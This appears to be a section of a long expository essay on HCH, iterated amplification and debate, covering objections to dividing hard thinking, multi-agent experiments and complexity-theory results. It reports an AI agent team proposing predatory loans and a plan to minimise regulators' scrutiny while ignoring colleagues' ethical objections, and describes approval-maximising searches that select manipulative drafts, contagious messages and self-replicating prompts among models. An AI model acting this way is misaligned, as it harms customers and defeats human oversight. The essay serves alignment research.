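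### Teams of AI agents without rival interests

Experiments with language models partly test Dai's explanation, because agents running on the same model have no careers to protect. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and total computation the same. Teams with a central coordinator did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning game in which each step depends on the one before. Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss to a "coordination tax", meaning that agents lose some information when they compress what they know into messages.

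Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, isolated this effect by giving a single agent the same list of subtasks as a team. They express the benefit of a handover as

gain = H(M | m) − β × Δ(m)

Here M is everything in the first worker's record and m is the message to the next worker. H(M | m) measures how much information the message leaves out, most of which is usually clutter. Δ(m) measures how much of the omitted information the next worker needed. The weight β is larger for more capable models, which handle clutter well and so gain less from short messages. In 18 comparisons, teams did better when messages kept nearly everything important, and poor messages hurt stronger models most.

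These losses support Wentworth's view that coordination is hard even among unselfish members. They aren't evidence of a ceiling, because Kim and colleagues gave teams no more computation than single agents, while HCH can use any number of workers. Yu and colleagues also prove that with unlimited messages, a team can reproduce whatever a single agent does if its members pass on the complete record each time. But this only helps if the next worker can take in the whole record, and a person with one day can't. Pointers let workers in strong HCH open any part of a long record but don't give them more time to understand it.

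### Ruinous cost and impossibility

Some tasks can be divided without using extra resources, some only by using many more, and some perhaps not at all. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, calculated the resources needed for three simple tasks when a team of language models splits a long input. In the table, w is the number of workers, N is the length of the input, and k is the number of links in a chain of facts. The table omits constant factors.

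| Task | Example | Time needed | Messages | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find one entry in a long list | Constant | Constant | w |
| Keeping track of a state | Is the number of ones in a string odd or even? | N/w + log w | w | N |
| Following a chain | Who is the boss of the friend of George? | k | k | w × k |

32 workers can count a string of 1,024 digits by each counting 32 digits and then combining their results in pairs over five rounds. This takes about 37 steps instead of 1,024, with the same total work. But following a chain of ten facts scattered among 100 workers still takes about ten rounds, because nobody can look up the next fact until someone has found the previous one. All 100 workers search in every round, so the team does about 1,000 units of work, while one agent with all the facts would do ten.

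Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that one agent can always do a team's job with about the same total work, if it can hold the whole input. Dividing a task can save time or let a team handle more material than one agent can hold, but it doesn't much reduce the total work. This fits Christiano's concession that amplification can't beat a single human who thinks forever.

Inefficiency alone doesn't defeat HCH, since it can use as many people as it needs. One programmer in the discussion of Wentworth's argument guessed, from a few projects with up to 100 people, that a team's output grows with the square root of its size. If that held at every size, the five billion people in a twenty-round tree would produce about 72,000 times as much as one person. This would be hopelessly wasteful for a company, but output would keep growing as people were added. Christiano accepts in *capability amplification*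 that the full computation requires exponentially large resources. Distillation is meant to avoid running it in full, so an inefficient division of work is tolerable if distillation works. Wentworth objects that the problems of real bureaucracies get worse as they grow, and that nobody has given a reason to expect this to reverse at enormous sizes.

Dai's free labour doesn't reduce the time each worker needs to catch up on what others have done. Suppose a problem needs 1,000 hours of new thinking, and each worker has one eight-hour day. If catching up takes four hours, 250 workers are enough. If it takes seven hours and 55 minutes, the job needs 12,000 workers, and if it takes the full eight hours, no number of workers can finish.

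People may also not know how to divide the task. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) proves that splitting a task correctly reduces how much earlier material agents must process, but the proof assumes that the whole course of the task is known in advance. An inventor doesn't know the course in advance, so finding a good division is part of the invention. Someone has to see that sampling and conjugate gradient interact before deciding that one worker should handle both.

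Besides shared goals and unlimited labour, Christiano therefore needs every idea the answer depends on to be divisible into pieces that one worker can absorb in the time available, with some time left to do something new. Yudkowsky and Wentworth need only one necessary idea that can't be divided this way. They have offered plausible candidates but haven't proved that any is indivisible, and the only proven example, the random function, is not something anyone needs to know. The workers could also get past a difficult idea without absorbing it by following written rules whose purpose none of them understood, but Yudkowsky's test case forbids this.

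## The objection that success would mean running a computation nobody understands

A clerk can find a square root by following a printed procedure without knowing why it works, and enough clerks could carry out any written method. Yudkowsky doesn't see how a crowd of limited people could reach a powerful understanding except by following procedures they don't understand, and he thinks their good intentions would then stop mattering.

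### Searle's room and the restaurant order

In his 1980 Chinese Room argument, the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the characters by shape, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes, and passes them back. With a good enough rulebook, his answers read like a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because the man runs the program and doesn't understand Chinese. Critics often reply that the man is only one component, and that the man, the rulebook and the paper together do understand Chinese.

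Yudkowsky grants that the room can understand Chinese when the man doesn't, but argues that the man's tastes then have no effect on its answers. Suppose someone passes in a menu and asks for an order. The man may love duck and hate tofu, but he can't order accordingly, because he can't tell which characters mean duck, or even that the question is about food.

The same goes for his morals. If good people operate the parts of a machine and none of them knows what the machine is doing, their goodness doesn't affect its output. Yudkowsky thinks it wouldn't help to let them write a different symbol from the one the rules call for. Workers in a group that used Hessian-free optimisation, the training method in his test case, couldn't tell whether the group was using it for good or evil, so they wouldn't know when to break a rule.

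Christiano described to Yudkowsky a version of this arrangement in which people who live for one day pass around the phone numbers of other workers and nobody has any concept of the whole. Yudkowsky then called the arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name he says Christiano found amusing and perhaps not inappropriate.

### The argument in premises

Yudkowsky put the argument informally. One way to set it out is:

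1. A person's good intentions affect a result only through what that person understands about it.
2. A group that reasons far better than any of its members must rely on ideas that none of them understands.
3. So the members' good intentions don't affect how the group uses those ideas.
4. Nothing else in the group's design makes it use them well.
5. So nobody has a reason to trust the group's answers.

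The conclusion is that trust would have no basis, which is weaker than a prediction that the group will do harm.

Premise 1 is too strong as written. People often protect things they don't understand by refusing to take part. A bank clerk who won't release money without two signatures stops some frauds without understanding any of them, and a worker in HCH could refuse to follow any procedure that came without an explanation. But refusing only removes options and doesn't help anyone use a difficult idea well. A group whose members reject everything they can't follow may be back under the capability ceiling. A weaker form of premise 1 therefore still holds, and it is enough to support the argument.

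Premise 2 is the weakest because it is ambiguous. It could mean that no member understands everything, or that at least one essential idea is beyond every member. The first reading is surely true, but premise 3 doesn't follow from it. Probably no engineer understands every part of an airliner, but for each part, some engineer knows what it does and why it is there, and can object if it is dangerous. Premise 3 follows only from the second reading. Yudkowsky's test case may contain an idea that is beyond every member, but he has no proof that superhuman reasoning must include one.

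A capable group can still have members with an overall view. The person at the top of the transit tree knows what the question is for and lacks only the detail. The people lower down may not know the purpose, and this can do harm. In Zhu's example, someone wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of helpers proposes increasing the number of views. A second group, which doesn't know why anyone wants more views, increases the figure by counting every view three times. Nothing in this example is hard to understand. One sentence about revenue might have prevented the mistake, though every sentence of background takes up some of a worker's day.

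Christiano rejects premise 4 because he thinks intentional harm requires problematic optimisation, which ignorance alone doesn't produce. If clerks multiply huge tables of numbers without knowing why, any harm comes from whoever chose the task, not from the clerks' ignorance.

### AI teams in which nobody watches the whole

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* says that a group can lack corrigibility, the property Christiano most wants to preserve, even if its members have it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues measured a similar loss in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (April 2026), which compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. Ten of the tasks were based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In all 12, the teams did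 better on the business goal and worse on the ethical one.

In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to target the most profitable customers, because it judged this to be predatory lending, and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. It scored 0.1 out of 1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. A team of agents running on the same model proposed finding customers in low-income areas and selling them 18-month loans with automatic offers to refinance, along with a plan to minimise regulators' scrutiny. The team scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

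Shen and colleagues attributed part of the difference to how the work was divided. In the software tasks, agents solved their own pieces and none kept track of the ethical goal for the whole program. In the business tasks, agents with narrow jobs, such as web searches or financial projections, concentrated on those jobs. Some agents raised ethical concerns, but others ignored their emails or left them out of later conversations.

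Any of these agents could have understood the loan plan, so the team went wrong without using an idea that was beyond its members. Yudkowsky's worry therefore applies more broadly than his example suggests. But the gap was much smaller with Opus 4.5, a model that had gone through specific tests of its safety as an agent, so dividing work doesn't always cause the same loss. Unlike HCH, the teams also had specialised roles and a client who wanted profit.

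### People as transistors

In the extreme case, the members understand nothing of what the group is doing. Wentworth points out that in some versions of HCH, people could act as transistors. A digital computer can be built entirely from NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two binary digits and returns 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. A worker can follow that rule from a one-line instruction. Four workers can determine whether two digits differ, and enough workers can run any computer program. Complexity theory makes this claim exact. If someone supplies a program for a superhuman AI, the group becomes as capable as that AI, though very slow.

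Even if all the workers are honest and kind, the program determines what the group concludes. An aligned program would give good answers, but anyone who had one could run it on a computer instead. An unaligned program would be as dangerous in the tree as anywhere else. Wentworth therefore calls this use of HCH entirely useless for alignment. Another participant in the discussion replied that the risk might be worth taking for someone who already thought AI would probably end in disaster. That is a reason to risk running an unaligned AI, but running it in the tree would not make it any safer.

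Nobody proposes running HCH with workers who behave like transistors, and a sensible person at the top wouldn't choose to. But a proof of the tree's power that allows such workers is no evidence that people who understand their work could solve the same problems.

People who can't design a good method could also find the program themselves, by trying millions of candidates and keeping the one that scores best. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Anyone can run it to check that it solves the cube and count the steps it takes. It is much harder to check that it isn't also doing something else, such as using the computer's memory to transmit mobile-phone signals. People who selected the program for its score wouldn't know what was in it, as they would if they had written it and understood each line.

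Christiano agrees that searching for something that achieves one aim can produce an optimiser with a different aim. Informed oversight would need to detect the unwanted aim, but how to do that is still an unsolved problem.

### Selecting for the members' approval

A group can start an unwanted search without writing any code. Suppose its members need a good explanation of a subject that none of them can judge reliably. The person in charge asks for many drafts, has readers rate each from 1 to 10, and then asks for variations on the highest-scoring ones. Each step is ordinary office practice, but over enough drafts the group is running the approval-maximising search that Yudkowsky warns about. He describes it as a genetic algorithm, a cycle of variation and selection.

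A draft can score highly because it is clear or because it exploits some weakness in its readers. Suppose one draft in a million manipulates readers into giving it a 10 regardless of its merits, and no honest draft gets more than 9. A manipulative draft then wins whenever there is one among the candidates. The chance of that is 0.001% with ten drafts, 63% with a million, and over 99.99% with ten million. Repeatedly varying the drafts could find a manipulative one sooner, by building on those that are already slightly manipulative.

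Christiano concedes that aligned agents can run such a search, so the dispute is over whether people can divide up hard thinking without one. They might ask for one explanation and check its steps instead of rating a million drafts. Yudkowsky doubts that this would be enough. The line between the two approaches is also unclear, because anyone who compares two drafts and keeps the better one is already selecting. Neither says how many drafts it takes for selection to become dangerous.

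### Messages that spread because people pass them on

Wentworth describes a search that needs no ratings. A worker deep in the tree ignores the question they were asked and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else, followed by an argument. If the argument is gripping enough, the next person up includes it in their own answer, and so does the next. People who receive such messages from several branches choose which to pass on. Even if everyone involved is trying to help, the message that reaches the top may be the most contagious of an enormous number, whether or not it is true.

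Rare messages matter because the tree is so large. With three helpers per person and 20 levels below the top, the bottom level has about 3.5 billion people, and 19 others stand between each of them and the person at the top. If people pass on an ordinary irrelevant remark one time in ten, its chance of reaching the top is one in ten billion billion. If they pass on a gripping message nine times in ten, its chance is about 14%. Even if only one worker in a billion writes such a message, the chance that at least one reaches the top is better than one in three.

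These figures are invented and based on each person deciding independently. Copies of one person would tend to decide alike, so a message may fool the copies at every level or at none. Making the overseer a team, or using different people at different levels, would reduce the risk of a message fooling everyone.

One writer on LessWrong argues that a way of framing a problem, a very sad tone or a seductive conspiracy theory can survive poor copying, because the next reader's ordinary habits of mind restore what was lost. A finely tuned pattern of flashing lights would spread badly, the writer argues, because a small copying error would ruin it. The most durable messages therefore probably wouldn't look like brainwashing. The writer calls these durable messages attractors, and thinks they would pull answers towards human psychological weaknesses and away from good reasoning, even if nobody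 looked for those weaknesses.

Language models show something similar. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics. They found that when a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved towards a stable end state that depended on the model rather than the topic. Conversations between two different models usually ended between their separate end states. HCH is more like the debates between copies, since the same person occupies every position. But the models had minimal instructions, and a worker with a definite question to answer may drift less.

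A reader of the LessWrong essay replied that the worry proves too much. If attractors would trap faithful copies of today's researchers, they would also trap the researchers themselves, whose work on alignment would fail anyway. The writer answered that HCH differs from ordinary research because it has only one psychology, the people in it can pass on far less than a researcher remembers from one day to the next, and each of them has to give an answer.

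Wentworth wasn't sure that contagious messages would be fatal. He thought that copies of himself, organised as a loose society of small teams, would watch for them, though he was much more pessimistic about most other people. He would also have been much more hopeful about a group that could run experiments, which can expose a falsehood that every reader finds convincing.

Another participant suggested devoting 90% or even 99% of the group's effort to monitoring and to training the members to reason well. Few companies could do this, but HCH can copy people freely. Wentworth objected that the same group would also have to do that work, and that it looked about as difficult as alignment itself.

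Christiano's concession also applies here. If people's choices about what to pass on amount to a search for persuasive messages, the group is doing unaligned optimisation, even if everyone in it means well. His idea of splitting dangerous inputs into harmless pieces might help, because a fragment of a persuasive argument may not persuade anyone. But a worker who sees only a fragment is also less able to judge whether the argument is true.

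### An answer that makes its reader repeat it

A third kind of unwanted search can arise because the equation that defines HCH may have more than one solution. Imagine a table T that lists an answer to every possible question. HCH is a table that satisfies

T(Q) = H(Q, T) for every question Q

where H(Q, T) is the answer Hugh gives to Q when his machine takes its answers from T. If Hugh meets a yes-or-no question that is too hard for him, he might put the same question to the machine and repeat its reply. A table with "yes" in that row satisfies the equation, and so does one with "no".

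A reader of Christiano's 2016 definition pointed out a worse solution, called a "universal answer". Suppose that anyone who reads a certain text U then answers any question with U, and that Hugh always consults the machine before he answers. The table with U in every row is then a solution, because Hugh asks something, reads U and answers U, just as the machine predicted. Nobody needs to have come up with U, since each copy repeats it only after reading it from another. The same reader suggested a milder case, in which HCH is irrationally convinced that God exists and can't communicate a proof.

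Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* contains a similar trap. Harry wants to find the two prime factors of 181,429, and he can send a note back in time. He plans to read the note from his future self and multiply the two numbers on it. If the product is right, he will send back the same numbers, and if not, he will send back the next pair. He reasons that events can be consistent only if the note contains the right factors. The note that arrives reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME". Harry is so alarmed that he copies those words and sends them back.

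Christiano replied that if one of the solutions is bad, someone has to do the work of ruling it out, and that he wouldn't count on a method finding the right solution without that work.

Hugh's rule of asking only smaller subquestions excludes the self-supporting U. If each question has a size, starting from 0, and Hugh always responds the same way to the same information, the table has exactly one solution. He answers questions of size 0 by himself, so his own opinion fixes those rows. Answers to questions of size 1 depend only on those rows, answers to questions of size 2 only on the rows for sizes 0 and 1, and so on. A table full of U fails at size 0, because Hugh never reads U there and has no reason to write it.

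This proof doesn't remove the danger completely. If Hugh writes U in reply to even one small question, everyone who receives that answer will repeat it, and U can reach the top of a tree that has only one solution. U behaves like Wentworth's contagious message, with a 100% chance of passing each level.

Training could also favour U. A model that learns to predict Hugh's answers may influence them, because Hugh reads what the model writes before he replies. The model's predictions are then more accurate when its answers make him more predictable, and U makes him perfectly predictable. Gradient descent could therefore lead the model to self-fulfilling answers that neither Hugh nor the developers wanted. Developers could guard against this by training largely on answers from people who hadn't read the model's output, but collecting those answers might be expensive.

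Texts like U already exist for language models, which would take Hugh's place in practice. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues had models communicate only with themselves or with other models. Self-replicating prompts, which lead any model that receives them to write something similar, tended to evolve naturally. Such prompts occur in natural language and work across different types of model. A worker in HCH would also have a question to answer and might notice that U doesn't answer it, so a text would have to be more powerful to spread there.

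### Whether people can check each step separately

Members could avoid these searches if they could judge whether a single step of the group's reasoning was safe by looking at it. In 2018, Yudkowsky argued that making this judgment is as hard as building an aligned AI. A written record of someone's thoughts leaves out much of what makes the thinking intelligent. For example, he says that a person who can reason aloud about Go but can't learn from playing it lacks part of general intelligence. The group would need steps such as "develop an intuition for Go by playing", and it isn't obvious what a human inspector should look for in them.

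Yudkowsky added that if people did know which properties of single steps add up to an intelligent and aligned whole, they could use that knowledge to build the whole directly. He compared amplification to making an aeroplane by learning to build birds, joining the birds into platforms and then joining the platforms. He argued that this wouldn't help anyone who didn't understand aerodynamics, and that anyone who did could build the aeroplane without the birds.

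Christiano largely agreed. He wrote that any safe way of amplifying an agent could probably also produce a safe AI without amplification, though that AI would need a great deal of computation, and that this was a great reason to expect amplification to be hard. He could see why someone might think that combining agents without new incorrigible optimisation was the whole problem. He guessed that this accounted for half of his disagreement with Yudkowsky, and that the other half was about whether anything like gradient descent could produce a model that is reliable even in the worst case.

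He still thought amplification could be useful. Computer scientists knew a procedure that would play perfect Go if it could run forever, but they needed repeated training to get a program that played well in practice. Similarly, a safe but impossibly slow method of reasoning could be the starting point for a usable AI. But Christiano would first need to find that method and show that people could follow it through hard problems without starting a search that none of them had chosen.

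## What complexity theory says about the power of HCH

Nobody can build an HCH and test it, but complexity theorists can replace the person with a simple algorithm, assume that training works perfectly, and prove which problems the whole system solves. Under these assumptions, even weak HCH solves problems far beyond the ability of any of its members. But the proof has people run a machine that none of them needs to understand.

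### Replacing the human with an algorithm

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced this kind of analysis in *AI safety via debate*, for a related proposal they found while trying to understand amplification better. In debate, two AI models answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which model gave the most true, useful information, and each model tries to win.

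Irving and colleagues replaced the judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time and answers yes or no. They put no limit on the models' computing power and assumed optimal play, meaning that the trained models do perfectly on their objective. The problems that debate can solve then depend on how many statements the judge hears. In the table, ∃x means "there is a statement x" and ∀y means "for every statement y".

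| Statements | The answer to q is yes if | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | ∃x ∀y ∃z … H(q, x, y, z, …) | PSPACE |

NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. A second statement can help when the judge can't check the first one alone, as in choosing where to go on holiday. If one model says "Alaska", the judge can't tell whether somewhere better exists. But if a second model can name an alternative and the judge can compare any two places, the first model can win only by naming the best place.

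Longer debates narrow a disagreement step by step. In an example from Beth Barnes and Christiano's *Writeup* (2020), one debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20 and the other says eight. The first has to explain where the nine are, and claims that five are up to 10, while the second says four. They then narrow the dispute to the numbers from 6 to 10, where one debater counts two primes and the other counts one. The judge can check that range directly. With numbers up to 2^40, about a trillion, 40 halvings lead to a single number, so a judge who could never count all those primes only has to add up a few totals and test one number.

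Irving and colleagues described these results only as analogies and didn't expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE. They also noted that PSPACE can be defined equivalently through polynomial-length games, which resemble debate, or through polynomial-depth recursion, which resembles amplification.

### What it means to access a class

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger extended the method to other proposals. His polynomial-time human, H, can also consult the model during training, and each consultation counts as a single step. The definition is:

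A proposal accesses a complexity class C if, for every problem in C, H can follow some strategy under which any model that performs perfectly on the training objective answers every instance of the problem correctly.

The definition lets H use a different strategy for each problem, so someone could give H the right method in advance. It also doesn't require H to be able to check the answers. Someone who knew that the model was optimal could trust its answer, but might have no other way to tell whether the answer was right. Hubinger notes that debate reaches only NP if we drop the assumption of optimal play and count only answers that a polynomial-time human can verify.

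These are his results from 2020, together with the earlier ones for debate:

| Class | What it contains | Proposals that access it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems a computer can solve in polynomial time | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | Problems it can solve with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Problems it can solve in exponential time | Weak HCH, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling, market making |
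| NEXP | Problems whose solutions it can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |
| R | Every yes-or-no problem that some program always answers eventually | Strong HCH, market making with pointers |

Each class contains all those above it. The results are lower bounds, so a proposal may be stronger than its place in the table but not weaker.

The EXP row includes three proposals not yet described. In approval-based amplification, H scores the model's answers with the model's help, and developers train the model to get high scores. Recursive reward modelling adds a second model that learns to predict the scores. In both cases, H can score an answer by how close it is to the one H would give with the model's help. A perfect model then gives exactly that answer, as in HCH, so a proof about weak HCH also covers these two proposals. In market making, one model predicts what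 H will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction.

Barnes and Christiano propose cross-examination as a remedy for vague arguments. A dishonest debater can loosely describe a computation whose full state is too large for the judge to read, wait to see which part the opponent attacks, and then fill in whatever details suit the defence. With cross-examination, the opponent can question a copy of the debater as it was at the start of the debate. This copy doesn't know where the attack will come, so the debater has to settle every detail in advance. The debaters can then argue about an exponentially large object while the judge sees only a few small pieces of it.

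### Running a machine one question at a time

Hubinger's proofs use a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that can run any program. The machine has a tape divided into cells and a head that sits on one cell at a time. At each step, it looks up the rule for its current state and the symbol under the head. The rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move, and the next state.

Hubinger's first proof placed weak HCH only at PSPACE. Each person received the whole tape, carried out one step and passed the new tape on. Because a person had to be able to read the whole tape, the method worked only for machines that use little memory. A reader then sketched a better method, in which people ask about single cells of the tape. Hubinger had already used the same idea for market making and was adapting it to amplification. He had published the stronger result by 22 July 2020.

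The people need only two kinds of question:

- What state is the machine in at time t, and which cell is its head on?
- What symbol is in cell x at time t?

To answer the first, a person asks for the machine's state and position at time t − 1, asks which symbol was in that cell, and looks up the rule. To answer the second, a person asks where the head was at time t − 1 and what cell x contained. If the head was on another cell, the symbol hasn't changed. If it was on cell x, the rule gives the new symbol. Questions about time 0 need no help, because the answers are in the original problem. (Hubinger counts cells from the head instead of from the start of the tape, which changes only the bookkeeping.)

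A small machine can determine whether a row of 1s has an even length. It marks each 1 with O or E, depending on whether the count so far is odd or even. At the end of the row, it steps back and reads the last mark.

| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | O | Right | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | E | Right | Even |
| Even or Odd | Blank | Blank | Left | Check |
| Check | E | E | Stays | Yes |
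| Check | O | O | Stays | No |

Given two ones, it runs for four steps:

| Time | State | Head on | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even | Cell 1 | 1 | 1 | Blank |
| 1 | Odd | Cell 2 | O | 1 | Blank |
| 2 | Even | Cell 3 | O | E | Blank |
| 3 | Check | Cell 2 | O | E | Blank |
| 4 | Yes | Cell 2 | O | E | Blank |

Nobody in the tree sees this second table. The person at the top asks only for the machine's state at time 4. Whoever receives that question asks about time 3 and learns that the machine was in state Check on cell 2, which contained an E. The rule for that combination gives "Yes".

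A chain of other people passed up the E. The person asked about cell 2 at time 3 learned that the head had been on cell 3 at time 2, so they repeated the symbol from time 2. The person asked about cell 2 at time 2 learned that the machine had been on that cell at time 1, in state Odd, and that the cell had contained a 1. They applied the rule and found that the machine wrote an E. The 1 was part of the original input, and the head hadn't been on that cell before time 1.

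These answers must be right at every time, because they are right at time 0, and if they are right at one time, the rules make them right at the next. Each question leads only to questions about earlier times, so no answer can support itself. A model does perfectly on the training objective only if it answers each question exactly as H would with the model's help. Every perfect model therefore gives the machine's true result.

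### A trillion steps and a 41-digit number

Suppose the machine may run for 2^40 steps, about 1.1 trillion, and the person at the top asks for its state at time 2^40. In binary, that number is a 1 followed by 40 zeros, so it has 41 digits. The head moves at most one cell per step, so cell numbers are about as short. Every question about the tape therefore fits on one line, even though the tape may fill about a trillion cells.

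In general, numbering the steps of a 2^p(n)-step run takes p(n) + 1 binary digits, which a polynomial-time human can write down. A machine that stops early stays in its final state, so the person at the top can ask about any step by which it must have finished. The same method therefore works for every problem in EXP.

The number of people roughly doubles with each step because each person asks two questions. Four steps need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 people below the top. For 2^40 steps, the number of people has about 331 billion digits. Most of them answer questions that others are also answering. A trained model could answer each question just once, but it would still have to answer about 2^80 different questions, or roughly a trillion trillion.

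The tree is also more than a trillion levels deep. In the simple recursion for iterated amplification, each round of training adds one level, so developers would need more than a trillion rounds unless the model could produce the later answers without that training. A tree whose depth grows only polynomially can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because an ordinary computer can work through it one branch at a time, storing only the current branch. The EXP result therefore applies to HCH as an infinite tree, and PSPACE is a better guide to what a feasible number of rounds could reproduce.

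Weak HCH with messages of polynomial length also can't solve problems outside EXP. If no message is longer than p(n) bits, there are fewer than 2^(p(n)+1) possible questions. In exponential time, a computer can fill in a table of all the answers the tree needs, starting with the questions that need no help.

Strong HCH avoids this limit because people can pass each other pointers to the tape on either side of the head. Each person reads one symbol, carries out one step and passes on the updated pointers, however long the tape has grown. This works for any machine that eventually stops, which is why strong HCH accesses R. The result depends on pointers to objects of unlimited size, which no real memory could store.

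### What the proof does to the two objections

The objection that small steps must hit a ceiling fails here on its own. People who know only arithmetic could answer the two kinds of question above in a few minutes each. Together they could run a program that lists every short training method, tests each one on a small network and reports the best. If Hessian-free optimisation was on the list and performed best, the group would find it.

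Yudkowsky's test case forbids this, and selecting methods by their test scores is the kind of search Christiano wants to avoid. So the proof shows that no computation is too hard to divide once somebody has written the program, but Yudkowsky and Wentworth were asking whether people could divide the work of coming up with the program.

The definition of accessing a class leaves out this work because it requires only that "H has some strategy". A reader of Hubinger's post gave the example of a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It runs in constant time because somebody has already put the proof inside it. Similarly, H's strategy for a hard problem contains a machine that solves it, and the definition doesn't count the effort of finding that machine.

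The other objection becomes stronger. The person asked about cell 2 at time 3 doesn't know that the machine is counting ones, and has no more influence on the result than the people who act as transistors. This doesn't matter in Hubinger's proof, because each problem is precisely defined and the machine is assumed to solve it, but nobody has a machine that provably chooses the best transit system for a city.

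Shah finds these proofs less convincing than the original one for debate. He uses complexity-theory analogies to see how a scheme is meant to outperform a human, and he doesn't expect any real scheme to work by simulating Turing machines, as these proofs do. In the debate proof, two players narrow a disagreement until one of them must lose, which is similar to why people expect debate to reward honesty in practice.

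But debate judges may also be able to decide questions they don't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a judge who knows no category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Both debaters accept that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. If one debater then denies that the free functor is unique, the judge can see that this is wrong without knowing what a functor is. Irving and colleagues expected the example to make readers uneasy, and said that only experiments could show whether people reliably reason this way. They also warned that people routinely reason with complex concepts that nobody can reduce to mechanical rules.

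*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reduces the judge's part even further. In a debate about a circuit of simple logic gates, one debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the location of that gate, its claimed output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, that is log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 43 bits for a circuit with 2^40 gates. The paper proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

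This leaves the judge with very little work, but the judge learns about only one gate in a trillion, and the result is reliable only because an opponent can find errors and is trying to win. The tree that runs the Turing machine has no such opponent, so if someone in it gives a wrong answer, the people above use it without checking.

### How much a person resembles an algorithm

Complexity classes describe how the work grows as a problem gets larger, but a person's resources are fixed. Satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition, or clause, in a list, are among the hardest problems in NP. Shah pointed out that he can solve any of these puzzles with fewer than ten clauses, but he can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that problem is in P.

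Another reader saw no obvious connection between these classes and real AI systems. Suppose that nobody has written a good program for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine, and an AI invents one that runs quickly. The AI has done something people had failed to do, but the problem was already in P. An AI could therefore be superhuman in many useful ways without solving anything outside P, and a proof that a scheme reaches EXP is little evidence about whether the scheme would find the turbine program.

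Fixed human limits hardly affect the construction in Hubinger's proof, since anyone who can copy a 1,000-digit number can ask about a computation that runs for 10^999 steps. The limits matter much more to someone who has one day to learn calculus and add something new to it. The analogy with complexity theory is most accurate for clerical work, but the dispute over how capable HCH can be is mostly about understanding.

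Recent research on debate often drops the assumption that H is an algorithm. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers yes or no without revealing how, and looks for methods that consult it as rarely as possible. A famous result in complexity theory shows that a single powerful machine, with no opponent, can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof rewrites the judge's reasoning as algebra, which nobody can do with a person's reasoning, so the proof does not carry over. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points out that earlier results of this kind fail when the computation consults human judgement, and recovers them only under extra conditions, such as requiring that the answer stay the same if a small fraction of the judgements are wrong.

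The proof about weak HCH doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't depend on how H works internally. The machine's rules could even include steps where someone asks a person for an opinion, if the questions are short. This would bring human values into the computation, but only at those steps.

### Which gaps between the classes are certain

Hubinger's final result puts weak HCH definitely above its members, because EXP contains problems that P doesn't. A computer with exponentially more time can solve problems that it couldn't solve before.

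His first result, which placed weak HCH at PSPACE, made it stronger than one person only if PSPACE is larger than P, which is widely believed but unproven. Debate's advantage over one person still depends on that conjecture, as does that of a version of weak HCH with a polynomial number of levels.

| Comparison | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| P and EXP | Proved different |
| NP and NEXP | Proved different |
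| NEXP and R | Proved different |
| P and NP | Open |
| P and PSPACE | No public proof either way |
| PSPACE and EXP | No public proof either way |
| EXP and NEXP | No public proof either way |

P and EXP differ, and PSPACE lies between them, so PSPACE must differ from at least one of them. Most researchers expect it to differ from both. *Doing my oracle duty*, an older post by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, treats the separation of P from PSPACE as unproved, and the question appears to remain open.

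AI systems proved a great deal of mathematics in 2026, so the list may change. In November, a Claude model proved that VP and VNP are different, as NDTV reported in *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Those classes are counterparts of P and NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication, and the proof doesn't settle whether P equals NP. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026), Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, advised readers not to expect AI to settle that question soon.

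### Whether results at the optimum matter

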